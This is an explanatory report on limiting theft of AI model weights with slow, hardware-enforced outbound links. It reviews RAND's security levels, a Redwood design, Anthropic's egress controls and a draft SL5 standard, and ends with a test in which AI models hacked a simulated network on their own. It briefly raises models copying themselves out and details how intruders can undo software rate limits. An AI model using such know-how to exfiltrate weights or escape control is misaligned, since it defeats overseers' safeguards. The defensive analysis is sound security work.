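# Slow hardware links as a limit on the theft of AI model weights

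## Why the size of model weights makes a slow link useful

The weights of the most capable AI models take up several terabytes. Security researchers have proposed protecting them by connecting the computers that hold them to the outside world through hardware that cannot send data out faster than a set, low rate. Because the files are so large, an intruder who took over every computer behind such a link would still need months or years to send out a whole model. So far, the idea exists as a proposal and a draft requirement.

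### What model weights are and who wants them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. When a language model answers a question, it converts the text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and converts the result back into text. The program that does this arithmetic is short. The model's abilities lie almost entirely in the weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

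*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why a thief would target a model's weights. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense, as well as the data collection and research behind the model. The thief then needs only the architecture (the layout of the network), which might be worked out from the weights themselves, and computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. The thief can also run the copy without the restrictions and monitoring that a company applies to its customers.

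Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists potential thieves in its security policy, as quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*: criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, the company's own employees and some state programmes. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from automating AI research, which would give governments strong reasons beyond money to acquire such a model or deny it to a rival.

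There is public evidence of the demand, but it concerns distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a better one. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) describes a joint advisory in which three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The NSA, one of the three, announced the advisory under a title that refers to "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". Distillation produces an imitation without taking the weights, so the advisory shows how much these companies want the capabilities but gives little evidence about whether anyone has taken weights.

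The owner of a stolen password can disable it by changing it, but the owner of stolen weights cannot recall them or stop them from working, and whoever holds them can copy them at almost no cost. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

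A stolen copy does lose its lead over models that anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long these models took to reach benchmark scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Benchmark scores are only a rough guide to what a government or criminal group would want from a model, but by this measure, a thief who took a year to copy the weights could have downloaded an equally capable model for free months before finishing.

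### From parameters to terabytes

Engineers call each learned number a parameter. The size of the file follows from how many parameters there are and how many bits the computer uses to store each one:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. A model of 3 trillion parameters at 8 bits each therefore takes 3 terabytes (TB), or 3 trillion bytes. The same model takes 6 TB at 16 bits per parameter and 1.5 TB at 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes each parameter less precise, but developers accept some loss because smaller models are cheaper to run.

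Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that its published weights came to 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI hardware, reports that Moonshot trained the model for a 4-bit number format called MXFP4. The extra half bit probably comes from the scale factor that the format stores with each block of numbers, and from keeping some layers at higher precision, as developers often do. At 16 bits per parameter, the same model would fill 5.6 TB.

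Network engineers usually quote speeds in bits per second, while file sizes are in bytes, so confusing the two changes an answer by a factor of eight. This happens in research papers too. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 1 TB model on a service with "1000Gb" of traffic a day, and say that a thief could get the model out in about a day. That is correct for 1,000 gigabytes (GB), but "Gb" conventionally means gigabits, and at 1,000 gigabits a day the theft would take eight days. In this report, Mbit/s and Gbit/s mean millions and billions of bits per second, and MB, GB and TB always count bytes.

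Comparing the weights with a model's ordinary output also requires the size of a token. RAND's rule of thumb is that three English words make about four tokens. A token is about four characters long, and each character of plain text takes one byte, so a token takes about 4 bytes. A system can also send a token's identifier, which is its number in the model's vocabulary, and leave the receiver to look up the text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card gives a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, and telling that many apart takes a little over 17 bits, or about 2 bytes. From here on, this report uses 4 bytes for a token sent as text and 2 bytes for one sent as an identifier. A million tokens then take 4 MB or 2 MB, and 3 TB of weights are as large as the text of 750 billion tokens.

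### The enclave and its way out

A slow link doesn't protect the weights if they can leave by another route. The designs therefore start from a weight enclave, an isolated network in one building that holds the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. In the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, those systems include the ones that train the model, the ones that run it to produce answers, and the tools researchers use to study its inner workings. Everything else stays outside and exchanges messages with the enclave across a guarded boundary.

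*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) identifies only two ways to steal the weights. A thief can carry them out physically, for instance on a hard drive, or send them out through the network connection. A slow link limits only the second, so it protects the weights only if measures such as guards, searches and locked racks prevent the first.

Egress is data leaving the enclave, and an egress cap limits how much can leave per unit of time, whatever the data are. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* uses the term "egress bandwidth controls" for restrictions on the flow of data out of the environments where weights reside. Most defences against data theft depend on recognising the stolen material, so a skilled thief can try to evade them by encrypting the weights or hiding them inside normal-looking answers. An egress cap still limits how much the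 thief can take, because it applies to all data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an adversary cannot have stolen more than 10 GB of anything, regardless of the method of attack.

### How long a theft takes

The exfiltration time is the time a thief needs to send a usable copy of the weights out through a given channel. In its basic form it is a division:

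exfiltration time = size of the weights ÷ rate of the link

Sending 1 TB (8 trillion bits) over a 10 Mbit/s link takes 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days. The table repeats this calculation for links of very different speeds and includes 10 MB of source code for comparison.

| Outbound link | Bytes per second | Time for 1 TB of weights | Time for 10 MB of source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s | 50 GB | 20 seconds | 0.2 milliseconds |
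| 1 Gbit/s | 125 MB | 2.2 hours | 0.08 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 12.5 MB | 22 hours | 0.8 seconds |
| 10 Mbit/s | 1.25 MB | 9.3 days | 8 seconds |
| Serial line at 115,200 baud | 11,520 bytes | 2.75 years | 14 minutes |

The top row gives the speed of a single fast port in a modern data centre. The bottom row gives the speed of an old and very simple kind of connection that engineers still use to communicate with equipment such as network switches. Its baud rate is the number of signal changes per second, and here each change carries one bit. The connection adds a start bit and a stop bit to each eight-bit byte, so sending a byte takes ten bits, and 115,200 divided by 10 gives 11,520 bytes a second.

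Transfer time is proportional to model size. Sending the 3 TB model takes a minute at 400 Gbit/s, four weeks at 10 Mbit/s and more than eight years on the serial line.

Rinberg and colleagues sort thefts by what the defender can still do about them. A fast theft is over before anyone can intervene. One that takes days or weeks gives an incident-response team time to notice and perhaps stop it. If it takes months or years, the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. The links in the first two rows of the table allow a fast theft, and in practice the third may too, if the intruder starts on a Friday night. The 10 Mbit/s link gives the team time to respond. Of the links listed, only the serial line would delay the theft of a 1 TB model for years even if no one noticed the intruder.

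The division assumes that the thief can use the whole link around the clock. A thief who wants to stay hidden has to leave room for normal traffic, and using only a tenth of the 10 Mbit/s link stretches nine days to about three months. Compressing the weights shortens the transfer by making the file smaller. The rate in the formula is the total for all ways out of the enclave. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and has each one leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. Separate limits on each server would do little against this because the small flows add up, so the cap has to be at the boundary that all of them must cross.

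### Why this does not work for most secrets

Security engineers do not normally protect data by slowing down a connection, because most secrets are small enough to cross a slow link quickly, as the last column of the table shows. A 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes long and would cross the serial line in about three milliseconds. Ten megabytes of source code would take a quarter of an hour. RAND chose to concentrate on weights partly because a model's architecture is so much smaller that an engineer can memorize it. Documents are small as well. The talk *Security* describes an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design.

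The larger a file is, the faster a link can run and still take a year to transmit it. For a 10 MB file, the link would have to be limited to about 2.5 bits per second, or roughly one character every three seconds, which is too slow for anyone to work with. For a 1 TB file, the limit is about 250,000 bits per second, which leaves the link useful because it can carry nearly 8,000 tokens of text every second.

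*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 Redwood Research post by Ryan Greenblatt, argues that weights might be easier to protect than dissidents' emails or source code because they are very large files. It might be possible to limit the data leaving the servers so tightly that even an attacker in full control of them could not get the model out, while customers still received their answers. This depends on how much data the servers must send over the model's lifetime relative to the model's size, a ratio Greenblatt called the main source of uncertainty in the proposal. For a developer's most powerful model, he expected the total output before compression to be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than the model, so it could still be a hundred times larger.

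A slow link therefore protects model weights only if they are much larger than the legitimate output that must cross it. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption in their draft and say that an organisation needs other controls where it is false. The formula also shows the maximum protection possible. The link must be fast enough for legitimate work, so exfiltrating the model can never take longer than legitimate work takes to send out the same amount of data. For a 1 TB model whose users need 1 GB a day, or about 250 million tokens as text, that maximum is 1,000 days. The service in Rinberg and colleagues' example sends 1,000 GB a day, and any link fast enough for that traffic could also carry out a 1 TB model in a day.

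## What has been proposed for weight enclaves

In a February 2024 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt proposed capping the data that leaves a weight enclave. A few months later, RAND published a report with numerical limits on how much may leave. Anthropic announced its own egress controls in 2025, and in 2026 the SL5 Task Force included a physical limit in a draft standard.

### Limits set as a share of the model's size

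RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and sorted the measures they discussed into five security levels. Each level describes the attackers that a system should be able to stop. A system at Security Level 3 (SL3) should be able to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. At SL4 it should stop standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups, and at SL5 it should stop such groups even when they give the theft top priority. RAND offers the levels as a guide for security teams and says they are not a complete standard. Limits on the total output of systems that hold the weights start at SL3.

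The SL3 limit is aimed mainly at a company's own researchers. RAND recommends that nobody should be able to read the weights directly, and gives three ways for researchers to work with them without doing so. The company can offer a few vetted functions, such as sending in text and getting tokens back. It can let researchers run any code on the weights while restricting how much data comes out. Or it can put them in a room with a computer that has no outside connections. For researchers who run their own code, RAND suggests keeping total output each year below 1 per cent of the size of the weights. Its example is a server with one connection that only accepts data and another that returns at most 400 KB an hour, or about 890 bits per second. RAND thinks this rate could suit individual researchers, since they cannot read more than about 100 bits per second.

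RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 GB of output a month and capping the number of accounts, for example at 50. At that rate, a single researcher would need 83 years to take a 1 TB model, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months. The quotas therefore protect well against one dishonest employee but much less well against someone who has taken over the whole system.

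At SL4, the limit covers every continuous connection to the outside, and hardware has to enforce it, for which RAND gives the example of "cables with limited bandwidth". The combined yearly output of all connections must stay below a certain percentage of the weights' size. RAND suggests 5 per cent but says more research is needed to set the figure accurately. The boundary can enclose a single machine or a whole data centre. If it encloses a data centre, the limit also applies to traffic between the data centre and the company's own offices. All traffic has to pass through specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code and supports only simple requests, such as asking the model for an answer. RAND suspects that cloud providers' standard services could not meet these requirements.

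SL5 keeps the SL4 measures and adds a choice between two kinds of storage. One is a completely isolated network. No more than 50 GB a month may leave it by any route, including discs and paper documents, and several people must review and approve whatever leaves. The other is a sealed device that can run and fine-tune the model but has no way to output the weights. It would resemble the hardware security modules that protect cryptographic keys. RAND expected companies to train models in the isolated network and serve customers from sealed devices, although it knew of no such device.

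The table shows what these limits would mean for a 1 TB model, with rates in thousands of bits per second (kbit/s).

| RAND's limit | Data out per year | Average rate | Time to send 1 TB | Time to send 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: server returning 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.9 kbit/s | 285 years | 29 years |
| SL3: 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 152 kbit/s | 20 months | 2 months |
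| SL4: 5% of the weights' size a year | 50 GB | 13 kbit/s | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5: isolated network, 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 152 kbit/s | 20 months | 2 months |

The last column follows from a warning in the report. A thief may be satisfied with a version of the model that stores each parameter in 4 bits, or with only part of the model, because many large models consist of sub-networks ("experts") of which only some process any given token. RAND therefore advises companies setting a limit to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they are in memory.

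At SL5, the 50 GB limit caps transfers that people have approved, and the SL4 limit on continuous connections still applies. The SL5 limit looks weaker than the SL4 limit because it is fixed, while the SL4 limit depends on the size of the model. The two allow the same amount of data only for a 12 TB model. The SL4 limit is so strict that the serial line described earlier, at 115,200 baud, would be about seven times too fast for a 1 TB model.

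RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about limiting output rates. Some thought limits would be extremely useful for preventing theft and would hardly affect legitimate use. Others thought they would not work and would severely harm legitimate use. The two groups may have had different uses in mind. For a 1 TB model, the SL4 limit allows about 12.5 billion tokens of text a year, which could be plenty for a small research group. The service in Rinberg and colleagues' example sends out 1,000 GB a day and would use up the year's allowance in 72 minutes. RAND adds that limiting the rate may stop being a workable defence if much smaller models become dangerous.

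### A data centre with one entrance

In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt describes a building designed around its outgoing cables. He wanted to protect the weights from people who would misuse the model and from the model itself, in case it tried to send out a copy. The building has thick concrete walls, a metal shield that blocks radio signals and a single entrance for people, electricity and data cables. People can come and go freely until training starts. After that, nothing leaves except staff, and guards search and scan them on the way out. Inside, staff work in groups of perhaps five who watch each other at all times.

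Several independent systems count the data leaving through the cables. Greenblatt suggests using fibre splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre so that each counter receives its own copy of the signal. To hide a large transfer, an intruder would have to falsify every counter's total. The company could have some counters made by an unusual manufacturing process, in case the usual suppliers' chips contain backdoors. The counters could also stay off the internet and show their totals on an attached display for staff to read in person.

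Greenblatt also proposes using upload cables that physically cannot carry data above a certain rate, so that sending out the whole model would take a long time even if the counters and other restrictions failed. These cables complement the counters, which can check the data sent so far against an allowance for the model's whole lifetime but rely on someone to notice when the total is too high and stop the traffic. A slow cable delays theft even if nobody notices it, but it applies the same limit to customers' answers as to stolen weights.

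Incoming data could use separate one-way cables, though Greenblatt did not know how easy these would be to make. He also pointed out that a computer can send information through the timing of its messages, which counting the bits would miss. To keep this leak small, the company might have to protect both the counters and the computers that operate the cables.

Other parts of the proposal reduce the traffic or make stolen data less useful. Researchers who use the model heavily would work in an adjoining data centre with its own upload limit, since much of their data never needs to leave the site. The company would compress answers to customers before sending them over the link. It could also keep shuffling the order of the model's neurons. This doesn't change the model's answers, but parts of the weights copied at different times would no longer fit together, so a thief would have to undo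 the shuffling or send more data.

Greenblatt gave about a 25 per cent chance that the proposal could cheaply force attackers to defeat the building's physical security to get the weights, and about a 60 per cent chance that compressing the model's output and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. He thought that a highly committed civilian organisation could probably track and control its uploads against all but extreme attacks. The percentages are one researcher's guesses about a design that nobody had engineered. Greenblatt wrote that he was not a security expert. He had spent 30 to 50 hours thinking about the idea and discussing it, including with experts, but no expert had reviewed the post.

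The post also notes that an upload limit does not stop an intruder who controls the servers from using the model there without the company's monitoring. Greenblatt thought this would probably be much less harmful than theft of the weights, and guessed that the company could make it hard to continue undetected.

### Egress controls in use at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had implemented "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". They were among more than 100 security controls introduced for the launch of its model Claude Opus 4, under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic adopted these protections as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. Most of the controls it names, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights, are established practice at other security-conscious organisations. It describes the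 egress controls as more specific to protecting model weights, because they make use of the weights' size.

The controls slow a theft down and also help detect it. Sending out a large model may cause unusual bandwidth use, and security systems can then block the suspicious traffic. Anthropic expects to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. This is a more modest aim than making the theft take years.

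The announcement doesn't specify the rate or whether hardware or software enforces the limit. Blocking suspicious traffic requires equipment that can distinguish it from other traffic, so the system must include more than a fixed-rate link. It could also include such a link, but nothing in the announcement indicates that it does. Anthropic's controls therefore show that a leading AI company limits egress to protect its weights, but they are not evidence that anyone has deployed a fixed-rate link for this purpose.

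Anthropic also had different attackers in mind from those at RAND's higher levels. Its full report on the measures, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes them as protection against attackers who do not work for a state. A software limit may be reasonable against such groups, even if it would be too weak against the most capable intelligence agencies.

To restrict outgoing traffic, Anthropic first had to find out what data was leaving its internal systems and why. It says this also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. A company installing a slower link would need the same information to know which traffic the link must still carry.

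### A draft requirement for a physical limit

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues makes this idea a requirement. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, from March 2026, concentrates on measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings and ordering hardware. Thiergart and colleagues thank, among others, security executives at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but note that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse the draft.

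Thiergart and colleagues describe attackers far stronger than those in Anthropic's plans. They compare these attackers to 1,000 experts who spend years on an operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state behind them. The threats they consider also include AI models that try to copy themselves out. They propose no measures specific to such models in this version of the paper, but they expect many of the defences against states to work against them too.

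The standard places the weight enclaves inside a larger network, the SL5 Network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The SL5 Network can span several data centres and offices, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic. Inside an enclave, only approved and cryptographically signed code may run, and nobody can write and test code interactively. Experiments that AI models design and run take place in the larger network, outside the enclaves.

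An enclave's slow link therefore leads into another closed network. A thief who got the weights across the link would still have to get them out of the SL5 Network. The link also carries no answers to the public, because nothing in the SL5 Network is publicly accessible. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that is close to automating its own AI research and uses its best model internally. RAND's levels and Greenblatt's design also cover models that serve customers.

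The draft builds on a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which many high-security organisations already use. One control, SC-7(10), requires organisations to prevent data from leaving without permission and to test whether they succeed. NIST's explanation suggests methods such as watching for unusual volumes of traffic and looking for hidden messages, but it does not mention a cap on total traffic. Thiergart and colleagues add a "physical bandwidth limitation on outbound flows from Weight Enclaves". Organisations must still monitor the traffic, but the physical limit is meant to hold even if the monitoring fails or an attacker gets around it.

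The draft suggests several ways to work within the limits of a slow link. A company can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, so their traffic never crosses the boundary. It can remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave, or send out combined results instead of raw data. It can have its most capable model send out only high-level plans for experiments, which weaker models in the larger network carry out.

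Another control, SC-7(21), requires each enclave to be in a single facility. A company can have several enclaves, but it may not connect them directly by network, because a connection fast enough for two enclaves to train a model together would also be fast enough to carry the weights out. Any transfer too large for the slow link has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They speculate that sites could instead exchange training updates once a day on physical media, and they ask for other ideas.

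### What the drafts leave open

Thiergart and colleagues do not say how slow the link should be. Under SC-7(10), organisations would choose a limit that suits the size of the model and the threat they face. An appendix lists the specific thresholds among the open questions, along with whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. With no number in the draft, an auditor could check whether a limit exists but could not use the standard to judge whether it is low enough. RAND's 5 per cent a year is a possible starting point, though RAND offers it only as an example.

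SC-7(10) also does not specify a technology. A serial line or a slow optical link could meet it, provided that its parts cannot carry data any faster. But the phrase "hardware-enforced rate limiting" in the control could also describe a network switch whose chip enforces a rate that an administrator sets. An intruder who took control of that switch could raise the rate, so this would be only a software rate limit in the sense used here. A fixed-rate link fits the purpose of the control better, since the limit has to hold after other defences have failed. The next version would be clearer if it stated that no command can change the rate.

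In July 2026, NIST released a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which examines threats to the computers, storage and networks in AI data centres as groundwork for later security guidelines. NIST invited comments until 25 September. The draft follows the US government's AI Action Plan, which calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

Guo and Tomlinson mention egress caps in one sentence of the draft, where they note that some high-security AI data centres can limit the rate of the gateways through which data enters and leaves. They give no figure, do not ask for the limit to be in hardware and leave it out of their recommendations. They also list rate limiting among the functions of the gateway that handles customers' requests, but a limit on requests does not by itself cap everything that leaves the building. For large transfers,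 they describe dedicated machines that move data in and out quickly, and they call for monitoring and logging there.

Current practice in training across several sites is far from what the SL5 draft would allow. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which connects data centres in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that the sites can train a model together in near real time. They warn that attackers could target these connections and intercept the traffic, but do not propose removing the connections. A company that adopted SC-7(21) could not use such a connection between enclaves. It would have to fit the training of its most sensitive models into one facility or find a way for distant sites to train together while exchanging far less data.

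## Why software rate limits can be undone and what fixed hardware changes

Servers, switches and firewalls can limit how fast they send data, so a company could use a few commands, and no new equipment, to cap the rate at which data leaves a weight enclave. An intruder who gains permission to run those commands can remove the cap. The protection therefore depends on what an attacker must do to raise the rate, which can range from typing one command to replacing a part by hand.

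### How an ordinary rate limit works

The usual method of rate limiting is the token bucket. Each token (unrelated to a language model's tokens) is a permission to send one byte, and the bucket is a count of unused tokens. The device adds tokens at a steady fill rate, r, until the count reaches the bucket size, b. A 1,500-byte packet (a block of data that travels as a unit) can leave only when the count is at least 1,500, and the device then subtracts 1,500.

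If the bucket has too few permissions, the device can delay the packet until enough build up (shaping) or drop it (policing). *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes a third option, which is to send the packet anyway but mark it as over the limit. Marking helps a network prioritize some traffic, but it would not stop a thief.

The bucket allows for legitimate traffic that arrives unevenly. Suppose r is 1.25 MB per second, which is 10 Mbit/s, and b is 1 MB. A server that has sent nothing for a second has a full bucket. It can send 1 MB as fast as its port allows and must then slow down to 1.25 MB per second. In any period of t seconds, the most it can send is:

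data sent ≤ rt + b

At most b + rt bytes can leave in a period of length t, because the bucket starts with at most b permissions, gains at most rt and loses one for every byte that leaves. In a day, the server in the example can send 108 GB plus a burst of 1 MB. The burst makes almost no difference to a theft of terabytes, so the exfiltration time depends on r.

If N servers are each limited to a rate r and a bucket size b, together they can send at a rate of Nr, with bursts of up to Nb. If each of the 10,000 servers in Rinberg and colleagues' example were limited to 10 Mbit/s, together they could send out 1 TB in 80 seconds.

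A token bucket also doesn't change the speed of the port. A gigabit port sends a 1,500-byte packet in 12 microseconds. To average 10 Mbit/s, the device must then wait 1,188 microseconds before sending the next one. The port is idle 99 per cent of the time, and traffic can return to a gigabit per second as soon as the device stops waiting.

### Who can change the rate

The change is easy on Linux, the operating system on most servers. The Linux kernel, the core program that controls the hardware, queues outgoing packets before passing them to the network card. An administrator can attach a token bucket to this queue with the tc command. The Linux manual page *tc-tbf(8)* calls the rate "the speed knob", and its example limits a port to 0.5 Mbit/s with a 5 KB bucket.

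Linux stores a rate limit as a 32-bit whole number of bytes per second, according to the manual page *tc(8)*. For a limit of 10 Mbit/s, that number is 1,250,000. Changing its highest bit from 0 to 1 would raise the limit to about 17 Gbit/s, far more than a gigabit port can carry. An attacker can also use tc commands to change, replace or delete the limit without editing memory. Once the limit is gone, Linux by default uses a queue that sends packets as fast as the port can take them.

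Linux reserves such changes for privileged users. The most powerful account, root, bypasses all of the kernel's permission checks, according to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*. An administrator can also give a program only some of root's powers, such as the power to configure network interfaces. An intruder who takes over a program with that power may not need root.

An intruder with root access can also leave the stored number alone and change the code that uses it. Root can load new modules into the kernel or start a different kernel, which could still display a limit of 10 Mbit/s without enforcing it. An administrator who checks the setting on a compromised machine therefore can't rely on the displayed value.

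An attacker can also alter the firmware of a network card or switch, which is the software stored inside the device that operates its chips directly. Someone who changes the firmware during manufacture or through a later update can make the device exceed limits that the operating system sets. Reinstalling the operating system would not undo the change.

### Five steps of enforcement

The table arranges rate limits by what an attacker must do to raise them.

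| Step | What sets the limit | What an attacker must do to raise the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software on the server that sends the data | Gain administrator rights on that server |
| 2 | A setting in a separate switch or firewall | Gain administrator rights on that device |
| 3 | Firmware or programmable logic | Install an altered version |
| 4 | A one-time fuse or a soldered setting | Open the device and alter or replace parts |
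| 5 | A component that cannot run faster | Replace the component |

A rate limit enforced by software on the server gives the least protection, because an intruder who has taken over the server to reach the weights already has permission to remove the limit.

Moving the limit to a separate switch or firewall forces the intruder to break into a second device. This helps most if the two devices have different administrators and run different software. But in many companies a small group of administrators manages all the network equipment, so an intruder with one stolen account could change every limit.

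A designer can also write the rate into the device's firmware and provide no command for changing it. The designer can do the same with programmable logic, a chip that loads the layout of its circuits from a file when it starts. To raise the rate, an attacker has to install an altered version of the firmware or file. A well-designed device accepts only versions that carry the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, so the attacker must steal the signing key, find a flaw in the signature check or corrupt the supplier. If the device accepts updates over the network, the attacker can do all of this remotely.

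A fuse in a chip is a tiny connection that the manufacturer or owner can permanently burn out. The chip reads its fuses when it starts and sets its speed accordingly. A soldered resistor can also set the speed by holding one of the chip's pins at a fixed voltage. But in many chips, the resistor sets only the starting speed, which software can later change. A link built with one of those chips is no better protected than one with a software rate limit, so the designer needs to confirm that no command can override the hardware.

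At the last step, the hardware's physical response limits the rate, so the device stores no rate setting that an attacker could change. A light detector, for example, needs time to respond to each flash, and flashes that come too quickly blur together. If an intruder makes the transmitter flash faster than the detector can respond, the detector can't read the data.

The difficulty increases most between steps 3 and 4. Through step 3, someone in another country could raise the rate. From step 4 on, someone has to work on the device by hand, so the attack needs an insider or a break-in. The guards, searches and locked racks that stop people from carrying out hard drives can also protect the link.

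Fixed hardware is also easier to inspect. An inspector who checks a switch setting sees only the current rate limit, which an intruder could raise afterward and restore before the next check. If the inspector confirms that a component cannot exceed a certain speed, that stays true until someone replaces the component.

### Why a gigabit port set to 10 Mbit/s is not a fixed-rate link

An administrator can set a gigabit Ethernet port to run at 10 Mbit/s. Unlike a token bucket, this slows the signals on the cable, so the port can't send even a short burst at a higher speed. This setting belongs to step 2, although it can look like a physical limit.

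Ethernet became faster in stages, from 10 to 100 to 1,000 Mbit/s, and many newer ports still support the older speeds so that they can work with old equipment. When two ports connect, they exchange lists of the speeds they support and use the fastest one they share, a process called autonegotiation. An administrator can slow the link by removing the faster speeds from a port's list, or by turning autonegotiation off and setting a slow speed.

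On Linux machines, which include many switches and firewalls, the command for this is ethtool. Its manual in Debian, a version of Linux, lists one option that sets a port's speed in megabits per second and another that turns autonegotiation on or off. An intruder with administrator rights can use the same options to return the port to 1,000 Mbit/s. Sending out 1 TB would then take 2.2 hours instead of more than nine days.

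The link's speed also depends on the port at the other end of the cable. If the outer port accepts only 10 Mbit/s, an intruder gains nothing by resetting the inner port, because the link still can't run any faster. If both are gigabit ports set to a slow speed, the intruder has to change two settings instead of one. If the hardware of either port cannot run faster than 10 Mbit/s, no command can speed up the connection, and the link reaches step 5.

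### What software limits do better

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026) that an engineering team could deploy simple software monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks, with no spending on equipment.

Software limits can also vary by type of traffic. Linux can sort packets by destination or by the program that sent them and give each group its own rate. A company could use this to reserve capacity for security alerts, or as part of a system of per-researcher quotas like the one RAND suggests. A fixed-rate link cannot distinguish one researcher's results from another's, so a single careless user could fill it and leave everyone else waiting.

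A company that doesn't know how much traffic its work requires can start with a generous software limit and lower it as it learns, as Anthropic plans to do with its egress controls. If the company chooses the wrong speed for a fixed-rate link, it has to buy and install new hardware.

In an emergency, an administrator can raise a software limit within seconds, for instance when engineers outside the enclave need several gigabytes of records to diagnose a failure. But an intruder who takes over the administrator's account can do the same. An intruder could also cause a failure and wait for an honest administrator to raise the limit. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues provides for large transfers on encrypted physical media, which is slower but leaves the speed of the link unchanged.

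The company can use both kinds of limit on the same traffic. Software inside the enclave would divide capacity among users, and a fixed-rate link at the boundary would cap the total. If an intruder removed every software limit, some users might get more than their share, but the total could not exceed the speed of the link.

NIST's catalogue of security controls, on which the SL5 draft builds, supports using hardware for the outer limit. Under control SC-49, organisations use hardware to separate parts of a system and enforce the rules between them. NIST's explanation, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-49 Hardware-enforced Separation and Policy Enforcement*, is that hardware mechanisms "provide greater strength of mechanism" than software ones. The explanation of the companion software control, SC-50, in Open Security Architecture's *SC-50 Software-enforced Separation and Policy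 Enforcement* contains no such claim for software.

CSF Tools' *SC-49* shows that NIST leaves this control out of its standard sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so it is optional even for sensitive ones. The explanation of the control is a general judgement without measurements, and it doesn't mention rate limits. It gives a reason to prefer hardware but doesn't show whether a switch chip with an adjustable rate would be good enough.

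### How likely an intruder is to gain control

Software limits would be enough if defenders could reliably keep intruders from gaining administrator rights. A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggests that they should not count on this. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which the institute published on 1 December 2026, describes how two OpenAI models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is the hardest the institute has built so far.

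The institute previously tested models on a small, weakly defended network called The Last Ones. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The Zero Energy network has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team reports that the design went through a security review and threat modelling, in which engineers work out how an attacker might proceed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

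According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power. However, the conditions favoured the model. No security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the model from helping with cyberattacks.

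These conditions make the result weaker evidence of how an attack on a well-guarded company would go. Active defenders might have noticed and stopped the intrusion, and the model might have needed longer without its head start. A weight enclave should also be harder to attack than an office network, since it has no internet connection and runs only approved code.

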